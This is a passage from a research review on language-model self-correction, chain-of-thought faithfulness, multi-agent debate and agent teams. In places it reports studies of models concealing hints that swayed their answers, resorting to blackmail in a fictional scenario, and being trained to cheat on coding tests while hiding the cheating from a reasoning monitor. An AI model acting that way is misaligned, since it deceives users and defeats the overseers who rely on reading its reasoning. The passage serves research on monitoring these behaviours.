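Still, every model's final answers were more accurate than its first ones, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 22.8% of its wrong first answers and changed 5.9% of its right ones to wrong. At those rates, revision would raise accuracy whenever the starting accuracy was below about 79%. The equivalent threshold for the small model that received a cue to reconsider was 51%. The tasks differ, but these revisions were clearly better than random changes.

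The comparison between models is rougher because Guo and colleagues could analyse only visible reasoning. This averaged 105 to 310 characters per puzzle for the GPT and Claude models and more than 19,000 for Kimi K3. The short traces may leave out most of a model's false starts.

The number of possible "aha moments" also depends on the task. Guo and colleagues counted 0.53 per rebus puzzle, 0.32 per AIME problem and 0.03 per MATH-500 problem. A study that relies heavily on MATH-500, like d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's, will therefore find few cases where a change of mind could help.

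The experiments suggest that training can teach models a limited ability to check their work. OLMo-3 became better at noticing arithmetic errors, and training small models directly to check answers improved their verdicts. The by-product explanation accounts for phrases like "wait" better than for the checking itself, since models can start or stop writing "wait" independently of their accuracy. The benefit of reconsidering also depends heavily on how often the first answer is wrong and how easily the model can recognise a better one.

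One obstacle to self-correction may be the chain of thought itself. Guo and colleagues took puzzles on which two Qwen models had a wrong answer and had noticed a conflict, then restarted the models with the clues and the conflict but without their earlier reasoning. Qwen 3.8 Max then kept its wrong answer in 9.1% of cases instead of 47.7%, but its share of correct answers rose only from 11.4% to 15.9%. Deleting the reasoning also caused new mistakes on puzzles where the model had been right.

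## Does the written reasoning show what the model relies on?

In the rebus experiment, written reasoning made a model stick with a wrong answer. In other cases, the text barely affects the answer. So a sentence such as "let me check that" is evidence that the model is monitoring its work only if the check could have changed the answer.

Written reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects what determined the answer. Some tests of faithfulness check whether the text omits something that influenced the answer. Others change the text or the model's internal activity and check whether the answer changes.

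### Hints that the reasoning doesn't mention

Turpin and colleagues tested for omitted influences in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe a typical version:

1. A model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers ask again and add a hint towards a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
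3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. A second model reads the reasoning and judges whether it mentions the hint.

Three small models left the hint out of their reasoning at least 80% of the time. According to Jia and Mu's *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen, Benton and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models also usually left out the hints they had used, mentioning them less than 20% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" although a hint had influenced their answer.

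Zaman and Srivastava object that reasoning can be incomplete without being false. They sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses that took the hint would mention it. If n responses took the hint and c of those mentioned it, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint and k = 16, the figure for Gemma 3 4B was close to 90%, while the other two models stayed below 50%. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata or marked with black squares, more samples hardly helped.

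A model that mentions a hint in 13% of its responses has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 responses, but someone who reads only one response will probably not see it mentioned.

A hint the model never mentions can still affect its answer through the reasoning it writes. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) collected 40 chains of thought in which a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model had followed a misleading hint without mentioning it. They removed the hint from each question, pasted increasingly long portions of the chain after it, and had the model finish each portion 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they pasted more text, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had apparently influenced many small choices in the reasoning, including whether to reconsider, since the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it saw a hint.

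### Cutting the reasoning short or adding an error

In the bill example, the dishes cost $5 and $8 and the drinks cost $4 and $3. A researcher changes the model's first step to "5 + 8 = 16", deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. If the model answers $23, it relied on the written subtotal. If it answers $20, the false step didn't determine the answer. The model may have corrected the step, or it may have ignored it and found the total some other way.

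Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran this test on a 175-billion-parameter model in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They also cut off its reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer, to see when the later sentences stopped making a difference. The reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

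The model's answers depended more on its reasoning in algebra, where reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. But answers can depend on the reasoning even when it barely improves accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the algebra answers were the only ones that depended on it more.

Jia and Mu took solutions that had led to correct answers, altered one step in each, deleted the steps after it and had the model continue. The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

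| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The two ordinary models followed errors more often on tasks they found harder. The researchers also used different kinds of errors across the columns, changing numbers in GSM8K solutions and mostly inserting false statements in the others. But when they changed numbers in BBH's multistep arithmetic problems, Gemma followed the error 64.5% of the time. Across 29 MMLU subjects, which all share a format, the rate ranged from 7.5% to 53.7%.

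The BBH figures are probably too high. When people checked a random sample, they judged that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of BBH cases, compared with 44% under automatic labelling. The 24% is still higher than the 15% they found for MMLU.

The DeepSeek model, which learned from a reasoning model, followed errors much less often. It is less clear how often any of these models noticed an error. Among the Gemma responses that did not follow an error, the share labelled as ignoring it ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the labelling model's instructions. Human readers agreed most with the labels from the instructions that gave 89%, so written corrections were probably rare.

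### When the task can't be done without the text

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) used a task much like tracking the five cups. A model follows four letters through up to 24 swaps between boxes and writes the arrangement after each swap. There are 24 possible arrangements, so a guess is right about 4.2% of the time. Without written steps, the capable models averaged 4.1% accuracy on problems with four or more swaps.

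Xin then replaced one written arrangement with a wrong one. The answers of the smallest Qwen3 models (0.6 billion parameters) followed the change 16% to 18% of the time, compared with 97% to 100% for the 14-billion-parameter versions. Much of the difference arose because small models often couldn't track the swaps at all. But among capable models, the larger ones still followed the change more often when Xin counted only problems the model had got right up to that point.

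Lanham and colleagues had found the opposite on most of their tasks, where larger models depended less on their reasoning. The two results would be consistent if larger models can answer more of the ordinary questions without written reasoning, since no model could do that on Xin's task.

The models depended on the text but rarely corrected errors in it, even though they could have checked it against the full list of swaps in the prompt. No model returned to the correct arrangement after more than 6% of the changes. The Qwen models might have caught more of the errors with their reasoning mode on, but Xin had switched it off.

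### Checks that come after the answer is settled

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final choice from its internal activity partway through its reasoning. They compared the probes with a second model that read only the text so far. On MMLU, the probes could predict the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B well before the text revealed them. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes and the second model improved at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, but their rates were less similar for GPT-OSS.

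On one history question, the probe predicted R1's choice with more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence stayed the same. On a question about Python, by contrast, R1's reasoning first favored the answer for an older version of the language. At step 38 the reasoning identified the difference between versions, and both the answer it favored and the probe's prediction changed.

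Boppana and colleagues conclude that second thoughts like this one usually reflect real uncertainty. In R1's MMLU responses, they made up 4.5% of steps when the probe's confidence was below 90% at some point in the response, and 2.0% when it was at least 90% throughout. R1 therefore wrote some second thoughts even when its answer never seemed to be in doubt.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped three reasoning models after every sentence and asked for an answer. Confidence typically jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. The jump often came after only 13% to 23% of the reasoning for Gemma 4 26B, and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. The text after that point often included hedging and rechecking.

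To see whether this later text mattered, the researchers changed 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME 2025 problems. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they changed numbers before the jump, and in 95% when they changed numbers after it.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the model could still read the intact earlier steps when only the later ones had changed. The later text also had some effect, since changing half of its numbers altered 28% of the answers. A check that overturned an answer would normally come before the answer settled, so the checks that come afterward are mostly ones that found no error and left the answer as it was.

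Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, scored individual steps. They slightly changed the numbers in a step and measured how far this moved the probability of the model's final answer, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too:

score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.70 in the first case and from 0.30 to 0.20 in the second, the score is 0.15. The researchers call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On a set of competition mathematics problems, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's were decorative.

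The score may undervalue steps that prepare for later ones, because the model has to answer immediately after the step being scored. Still, removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps left the accuracy of one large model, Nemotron3-Super-120B, mostly unchanged.

Some of the decorative steps were self-checks. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers before a correct check, and the model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer. In another, the model followed the check and recovered. Strengthening a pattern in the model's internal activity could also make it use checks it would otherwise have ignored. A check's effect therefore doesn't depend only on its content.

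### Corrections that the text doesn't show

A model can also recover from an error without writing that it found one. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the reasoning of four models. In one case, the mistake led the written reasoning to a conclusion of $20, but the model then gave the correct final answer of $18.

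Three DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters recovered from an error in their reasoning without writing a correction on 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems. They wrote an explicit correction on fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B wrote a correction more often, on 42.7% of the problems, and recovered without one on 20.1%.

The models might have memorised the answers or solved the problems again from the beginning. Phan and colleagues found the same result on newly written problems, and also when they hid the question after the reasoning. The second test isn't conclusive, because the reasoning may contain enough numbers for the models to redo the sum. But they also found a pattern of internal activity linked to these recoveries. Strengthening it made the models better at identifying mistakes, and weakening it made them worse.

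Hidden correction seems much rarer for a model's own errors. The 8-billion-parameter R1 model reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning on 17.5% of the unaltered GSM8K problems, and its final answer was right on only about one in nine of these. The model can easily work out that an inserted "3 + 4 = 6" is wrong, but its own errors often come from misunderstandings.

### Why the studies disagree

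The disagreement is partly about definitions. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 commercial and open models. When the models classified reviews as positive or negative, deleting a sentence changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 88% of the time, but changed GPT-5.4's only 0.1% of the time.

A model can need its reasoning as a whole even if deleting one sentence rarely changes its answer. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of GSM8K problems without reasoning and 96% with it, yet deleting a single sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. Presumably the remaining sentences contained enough of the same information.

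*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) defines faithfulness differently. It compares the earlier steps that a step logically needs with those the model's predictions depend on. By this definition, less faithful reasoning was associated with greater uncertainty, but not consistently with whether the answer was right.

How an experiment is run can also reverse its result. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that errors had the largest effect 70% to 85% of the way through a chain. Jia and Mu found that early errors had the largest effect, leading to wrong answers 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for late ones. Ye and colleagues measured the model's confidence immediately after the altered step, so a late error was the last thing the model read before answering. Jia and Mu let the model continue,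 so early errors could affect more of the later steps.

Edits can also produce text that the model would never have written. Macar and colleagues tested the effect of such edits in a fictional scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail. Inserting handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns into the reasoning had almost no effect. The researchers then sampled many possible next sentences from the model and chose ones with the same meaning. Some of these reduced the rate of blackmail by up to 100%. An inserted sentence may have little effect because it doesn't fit the surrounding text, so a small effect doesn't prove that the written reasoning has no influence on what the model does.

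Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, avoided editing the text by changing the model's internal activity instead. Their tasks consisted of looking up a chain of facts about invented words:

1. The model solves the task and writes down each intermediate word.
2. It solves a second version, in which one fact is different and leads to another word.
3. The researchers copy the model's internal activity at that word from the second run into the first.
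4. They see whether the final answer changes to the one that the other word implies.

The copying method changed Qwen3-4B's answer as predicted 76.9% of the time, compared with 88.2% for editing the written word on the same problems. The gap was largest on the easiest problems. The researchers conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its steps. But the copying method could understate that reliance, since copying the activity for the underlying fact itself changed the answer only 83% of the time.

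### Reading the reasoning to oversee a model

A model's written reasoning is most useful for catching errors or misconduct when the model can't do the task without it. On easier tasks, the reasoning can leave out what decided the answer, so reasoning that looks sound is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this form of oversight a "new and fragile opportunity". Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the fragility in *Monitorability Is Trainable* by training a 7-billion-parameter model to cheat on programming tests and hide the cheating from software that read its reasoning. The software then caught only 1.4% of the cheating solutions. Further training, which rewarded reasoning that made the model's output easier to predict, raised this to 37.4%, with false alarms on 3.9% of honest solutions.

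## Do models that debate each other catch more errors?

Other models can also read a model's written reasoning and may catch mistakes it missed. In a multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Debate usually beats a single answer, but it mostly ties with or loses to a simple vote that uses the same amount of computation.

### How a debate runs

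Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the basic protocol. Suppose three copies of one model have to work out 12 + 7 × 5 + 9 − 4 × 6, which is 32:

1. Each agent answers without seeing the others. The first gets 32. The second adds 12 and 7 before multiplying and gets 80. The third makes a slip in addition and gets 42.
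2. A program shows each agent the other two answers, with their reasoning, and asks it to answer again. The second agent sees that the first multiplied before adding, and changes its answer to 32. The third keeps 42.
3. The agents read the new answers, two of which are now 32. The third agent redoes its addition and switches too.
4. The program takes a vote, and 32 wins.

The exchange helped because a vote on the first answers would have been a three-way tie. But if the second and third agents had both answered 80, the first might have switched its answer to match theirs.

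Du and colleagues hoped that asking agents to reach a consensus would remove or correct facts the agents disagreed on. This might work because models' blind spot for their own errors may not extend to errors in another agent's message.

Liang, He and colleagues (2023) worried that a model gets stuck on its first answer, a problem they call "Degeneration-of-Thought" in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. In their version of debate, the debaters have to argue against each other, and a judge decides the final answer.

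### Debate against a vote

Huang and colleagues compared debate with self-consistency, a vote over independent answers, using the same number of answers for both. Three agents debating for two rounds produce nine answers, counting their initial three. On the full GSM8K test set, rather than the 100 problems used in the original experiment, GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% with debate and 88.2% with a vote over nine answers. Debate had scored 83.2% after the first round, so the second round did not improve accuracy.

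Even this comparison favors debate, because agents also have to read each other's messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many independent samples would use as many tokens as a debate in which K agents each answer T times:

KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

Here r is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. If r is 0.8, three agents that each answer three times use about as many tokens as 19 samples.

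Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of having several agents from that of letting them talk. They took a vote on five agents' first answers, let the agents debate, and took a second vote. The table gives average accuracy over seven tests, ranging from arithmetic to medicine.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote before any debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
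| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The averages combine tests with very different results. The accuracy of Qwen's vote on arithmetic fell from 99% to 76% after two rounds of debate, but on the other six tests debate and voting were almost equal, at 73.4% and 73.2%. Llama's debates still scored about 2.5 points lower than voting when arithmetic was excluded.

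Measurement details can reverse results like these. With Qwen on GSM8K, voting scored 94.0% and two rounds of debate scored 88.7%. When Choi and colleagues used an older program to extract the final answers from the text, debate scored 75.3% and voting scored 67.0%.

Technical faults can also make debate look worse than it is. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng tested 23 open models in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026). Long debates overflowed some models' context windows, and those models then returned empty answers. Fixing this shrank debate's deficit against voting from 1.8 points to 0.1. In the corrected results, averaged over four tests, single answers scored 80.4%, debates with three agents and three rounds of answers scored 84.4%, and votes over nine answers scored 84.8%.

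Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine published studies of multi-agent systems, including debates. Across 474 comparisons with a vote or with a baseline under the same resource limit, the multi-agent system did no better 74% of the time and was 4.2 points less accurate on average. Six of the nine studies were skeptical audits, so these figures don't represent the whole literature.

### Why talking may leave accuracy unchanged

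Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Their model works like an urn of marbles. Suppose an agent's urn holds six marbles for the right answer and four for a wrong one. It answers by drawing a marble at random and putting it back, so it is right with probability 0.6. After each round, it adds one marble for every answer given, including its own. Five such agents will give three right answers on average, so the agent's expected chance of being right in the next round is

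(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.6

In general, if the urn holds S marbles, the agents give n answers and each is right with probability p, the expected new probability is

(S × p + n × p) / (S + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Each agent's chance of being right can still change in a particular debate. It rises to 0.67 if four of the five agents answer correctly and falls to 0.53 if only two do, but such changes cancel out on average.

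A majority vote can raise accuracy even when no agent improves. In this example, the majority of five independent answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one exchange, that would fall to 67.5%, because the agents have all moved in the same direction and are more likely to be wrong together.

The proof covers identical agents that all see each other's answers. If each agent sees only some of the others, an agent's expected accuracy can drift towards that of its neighbours. More importantly, the proof assumes that agents only count answers, so right and wrong answers have equal influence, however good the arguments for them. This leaves out the hope behind debate, which is that sound reasoning persuades more than faulty reasoning. Experiments have to show whether real agents respond to the quality of the arguments.

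In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents hardly changed from round to round on most tests, as the theorem predicts. But communication made the agents worse on arithmetic and formal logic. A single Qwen agent got 81.4% of the arithmetic questions right, while the debating agents averaged only 54.0% after their first exchange. On formal logic, their average fell from 49.4% after the first exchange to 40.5% after the fifth.

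Ferreira and colleagues found that debate made their agents more accurate. It changed 7.6% of the agents' individual answers from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. However, a vote among nine independent answers was at least as accurate as debate.

Debate could do better than voting if right answers had more influence than wrong ones. To test this, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning a right answer. Qwen's average score after five rounds rose to 82.9%, six points above voting. They also tried a method that didn't need an answer key, telling agents to keep any answer that matched the majority. The average after two rounds was then about 76%, slightly below voting.

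### Agreement and confidence

Agents that read each other's answers tend to converge on one answer, whether or not it is right. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a model debate and another ten each revise their own answers in isolation. Each team then voted on a final answer. With Qwen2.5-7B on 100 hard exam questions, the isolated team scored 66.7%, the debaters 60.7%, and a single answer 57.3%. The debate used 17,401 tokens per question and the isolated team used 6,170.

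In a third team, each agent read reasoning about unrelated problems before revising its answer. This team scored 65.0%, so messages about the actual question did more harm than irrelevant ones.

The debaters adopted the most common answer from the previous round 85.5% of the time, and 77.2% of the time when each agent saw only two others. Following the majority can be reasonable, and the agents corrected 18.9% of wrong answers while changing 12.9% of right answers to wrong ones. But by the break-even formula for self-correction, revision at those rates raises accuracy only if initial accuracy is below about 59%, which left little room for improvement. The agents also lost some of the variety that makes a vote useful. At least one debater had the right answer to 74.3% of the questions.

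Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear difference between debate and isolation, but Ministral-3-8B scored 20.7% in debate on a set of mathematics problems, against 48.3% in isolation. The program cut each agent's reasoning to about 140 tokens before passing it on, which may have made good arguments harder to recognise.

Convergence also makes agreement less useful as a sign that an answer is right. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, five copies of Llama-3.1-8B agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions after debating, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. A program that accepted unanimous answers without further checks would accept many more errors after a debate.

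Debaters can also become more confident as they argue. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) asked debaters to estimate their chance of winning. In debates between different models, the average estimate rose from 72.9% at the start to 83.3% at the end. Only one side can win, so accurate estimates would average 50%. When models debated copies of themselves and knew that the odds were even, their estimates still rose from 50% to 57.1%. These figures concern winning an argument rather than finding the right answer, but they suggest that debaters give too little weight to the other side's arguments.

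### Choosing which questions to debate

If debate corrects some answers and spoils others, a program could reserve it for questions where it is likely to help. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) looked for a way to make this choice with little compute. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 300 questions that each require several facts. A vote over three answers scored 40.3%, and a debate between two agents with a moderator scored 43.7%. Using the answer key to pick the better method for each question would have scored 56.0%.

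They then checked whether disagreement among the three answers predicted where debate would help.

| The three answers | Questions | Debate corrected the vote | Debate spoiled the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two agree | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All differ | 74 | 16 | 2 |

Debate was fairly safe when all three answers differed, partly because there were few correct votes to overturn (about 12 on those 74 questions). The 47 cases where debate helped were spread across all three groups. In 31 of them, at least two answers had agreed, so disagreement would have given little or no warning. The paper's abstract reports that 66% of the helped cases had unanimous votes, but its table shows that this figure includes two-to-one votes.

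Debating only when all three answers differed scored 45.0%, 1.3 points better than always debating, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues also asked Llama to criticise its unanimous answers and decide whether to keep them. It changed all 127, though the wording of the prompt may have encouraged this. About half of the original answers had been right.

### Debaters that differ

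Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so adding copies helps less than their number suggests. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, express this with a formula for averaging estimates. If the errors of N agents have an average correlation of ρ, the agents are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten agents are worth only 1.8. The formula is a rough guide for votes, which don't average numbers.

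Their system preserves disagreement by passing on only the messages that differ most from each other and from the majority. With each of four small models, its average accuracy over six tests was 1.1 to 5.9 points higher than that of a majority vote. However, a vote over first answers takes fewer model calls, so extra computation could explain part of the gain.

Using different models is a more direct way to get different errors. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for single-model teams. Yet across 80 teams of three models, debate scored 1.0 point lower than a vote over nine answers from the same models, so voting was enough to get the benefit of mixing. A strong model can also do better with copies of itself than with weaker partners. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that mixed teams of models with 7 to 8 billion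 parameters mostly failed to beat the best single-model team.

On MMLU, debating teams of five agents drawn from four models, with the weakest model used twice, scored 2.8 points higher than votes over fifteen answers from the same models. This was the only clear win for debate in about twenty fair comparisons of mixed teams, so chance may have played a part.

Giving copies of one model different roles has had mixed results. Ferreira and colleagues found that three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 7.3 points, and that more varied personas recovered only part of the loss. Choi and colleagues tested a team that included a "doctor" and a "psychologist" on 272 medical questions. The team scored 84.2% after debate and 82.4% with a vote, a difference of five questions.

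Training may help agents make better use of what others write. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), a team of models from two families, trained for debate, improved by an average of 5.0 points when they debated. This doesn't show that debate would beat a vote with the same budget.

### Information that others lack

Debate has a clearer purpose when agents have different evidence, because voting can't combine that evidence. If all the agents have the same prompt, their messages can't add information about the answer that isn't already in the prompt, although they may help a model that reasons imperfectly.

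Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested debate with a task in which five agents choose among four candidates. All five see the same four facts, which favor a wrong candidate. Each also sees two of six other facts, which favor the right candidate. Debate scored 18.2%. A vote over 30 independent answers used almost as many tokens and scored 1.0%, so communication helped in this comparison.

The agents still did worse than random guessing, which would score 25%. Agents that read messages about other problems scored 24.8%, and a single agent with all the facts scored 92.5%. Every agent mentioned all its private facts in only 6% of problems, so the debate may have helped mainly by making the agents less committed to their first choice, without pooling much evidence.

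A judge that can check claims could stop debaters from talking each other out of right answers. Given how often Qwen corrected and spoiled answers in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, debate stops helping once accuracy reaches about 59%. If a judge accepted 90% of the corrections and only 10% of the changes that spoiled right answers, debate would help until accuracy reached about 93%. The judge may only need to check the claims the debaters dispute, rather than solve the whole problem. In their review of earlier work, Ferreira and colleagues note that debate helps most clearly when the participants have unequal information.

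There is less evidence on whether checking helps agents combine what they know. In an exploratory test on 80 programming problems, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the information among agents and added outside verification. Debate scored 8.7 points higher than the same procedure with irrelevant messages, but the margin of error ranged from 1.3 points lower to 18.8 points higher.

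## When does dividing work among agents help?

Agents in a debate all work on the same question, but agents can also divide a job so that each does a different part and reads different material. The team can then cover more material, but each agent sees only some of it and learns about the rest through messages. Dividing the work tends to help when the parts are fairly separate, but it often makes results worse when each step depends on the one before.

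### Four ways to connect agents

Suppose three agents have to assess a planned merger. One reads news about regulators, another reads the company's official filings, and the third looks at how the merger would affect operations. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared four arrangements for teams like this:

- **Independent:** the agents never communicate. Each sends its result to an aggregator, which joins the results without comparing them.
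- **Centralized:** an orchestrator divides the task, sends each agent its part and reads what comes back. It can check the results and ask for more work, but the agents don't message each other.
- **Decentralized:** every agent exchanges messages with all the others for several rounds until they agree, as in a debate.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the work, and the agents can also message each other.

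As agents are added, the number of messages grows at a rate that depends on who writes to whom. If ten agents each write to all the others once per round, they send 90 messages. If an orchestrator instead writes once to each of the ten and each replies, the total is 20.

MetaGPT, an influential 2023 system, copied the division of labour in a software company. Agents in roles such as product manager, architect and engineer each produced a document or code for the next agent to build on.

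Agents from different developers also need a common message format. The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents describe their abilities, hand over tasks and return results, much as the Model Context Protocol connects models to tools. Agent2Agent standardises the messages but doesn't check whether they are true.

### A research team in use

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the centralized team behind the Research feature in Claude:

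1. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context, because the system cuts off contexts longer than 200,000 tokens.
2. It creates subagents, usually three to five at a time, and gives each one an objective, an output format, advice on sources and a clear limit to its task.
3. Each subagent searches the web in its own context, evaluates what it finds and returns a condensed report.
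4. The lead agent combines the reports and decides whether it needs more research.
5. A separate agent matches the claims in the final text to their sources.

A team with Claude Opus 4 as leader and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. When asked to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team split the work into separate tasks and found the answers. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find them.

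The team also used far more computation. In Anthropic's data, single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and teams about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% gain is therefore good evidence that the team was useful, but not that it would beat a single agent using the same number of tokens. A single agent might not use that many tokens well, though, because everything it read would have to pass through one context.

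At first, the lead agent divided work poorly. When it told subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both looked into 2025 supply chains. Early versions sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question. The developers fixed much of this by writing rules into the prompt, such as using one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, and more than ten subagents for complex research. As with the SCAN prompts, people supplied an important part of the decomposition.

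Anthropic advised against using teams of agents for tasks in which all agents need the same context or the parts depend heavily on each other. In 2025 it said most coding tasks were of this kind.

### Six kinds of task on one budget

Kim and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the arrangement from the effect of extra computation. They gave single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and total budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each ran alone and in all four arrangements on four benchmarks. In a 2026 revision, the researchers tested eight of the models on two more benchmarks, bringing the total to 260 configurations.

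The table gives the single agents' average score and the relative change for two kinds of team. For example, a change of −70.0% means the score fell from 56.8% to 17.0%.

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
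| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Decentralized teams did best on office tasks (+5.6%) and web research (+9.2%). Averaged over all benchmarks and arrangements, teams did about as well as single agents (−0.3%), but that average combines large gains on some tasks with large losses on others. *Do More Agents Help?*, a 2026 comparison of seven setups on ten benchmarks with GPT-4.1, also found both gains and losses, depending on the task.

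Logs from PlanCraft show how dividing a task can hurt performance. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do.

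Financial analysis is easier to divide, because agents can study regulators, filings and operations at the same time. The centralized team scored 28 percentage points higher than the single agent, and the independent team, whose agents never communicated, scored about 20 points higher. Most of the gain therefore came from working in parallel, and the rest may have come from the orchestrator's coordination and checks.

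Messages also use up a fixed budget. Single agents took an average of 7.2 turns per task, centralized teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. If 4,800 tokens were spread evenly over the turns, a single agent would have about 670 per turn and a hybrid team about 110. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi expresses the squeeze as a formula. If K agents each take T turns, share a budget of B tokens and use S tokens in total on instructions and message histories, the number left for reasoning in each turn is

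(B − S) / (K × T)

If five agents share a budget of B = 10,000 tokens and each uses 500 for instructions and messages, 7,500 tokens remain for reasoning. With three turns per agent, that is 500 tokens per turn. A single agent with the same 500-token overhead could use 9,500 tokens for reasoning in one turn.

The choice of model for each role matters too. In a smaller test on web research, Kim and colleagues found that teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than the reverse in all three model families. The orchestrator may matter less when the workers do most of the searching and reading. All these models are now well behind the best available. The two added benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, so small differences on them are weak evidence.

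### How much do the scaling figures predict?

The study's most quoted numbers are its error-amplification factors. Kim and colleagues estimated from the logs how far errors spread through each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Error-amplification factor |
|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 |
| Centralized | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 |
| Independent | 17.2 |

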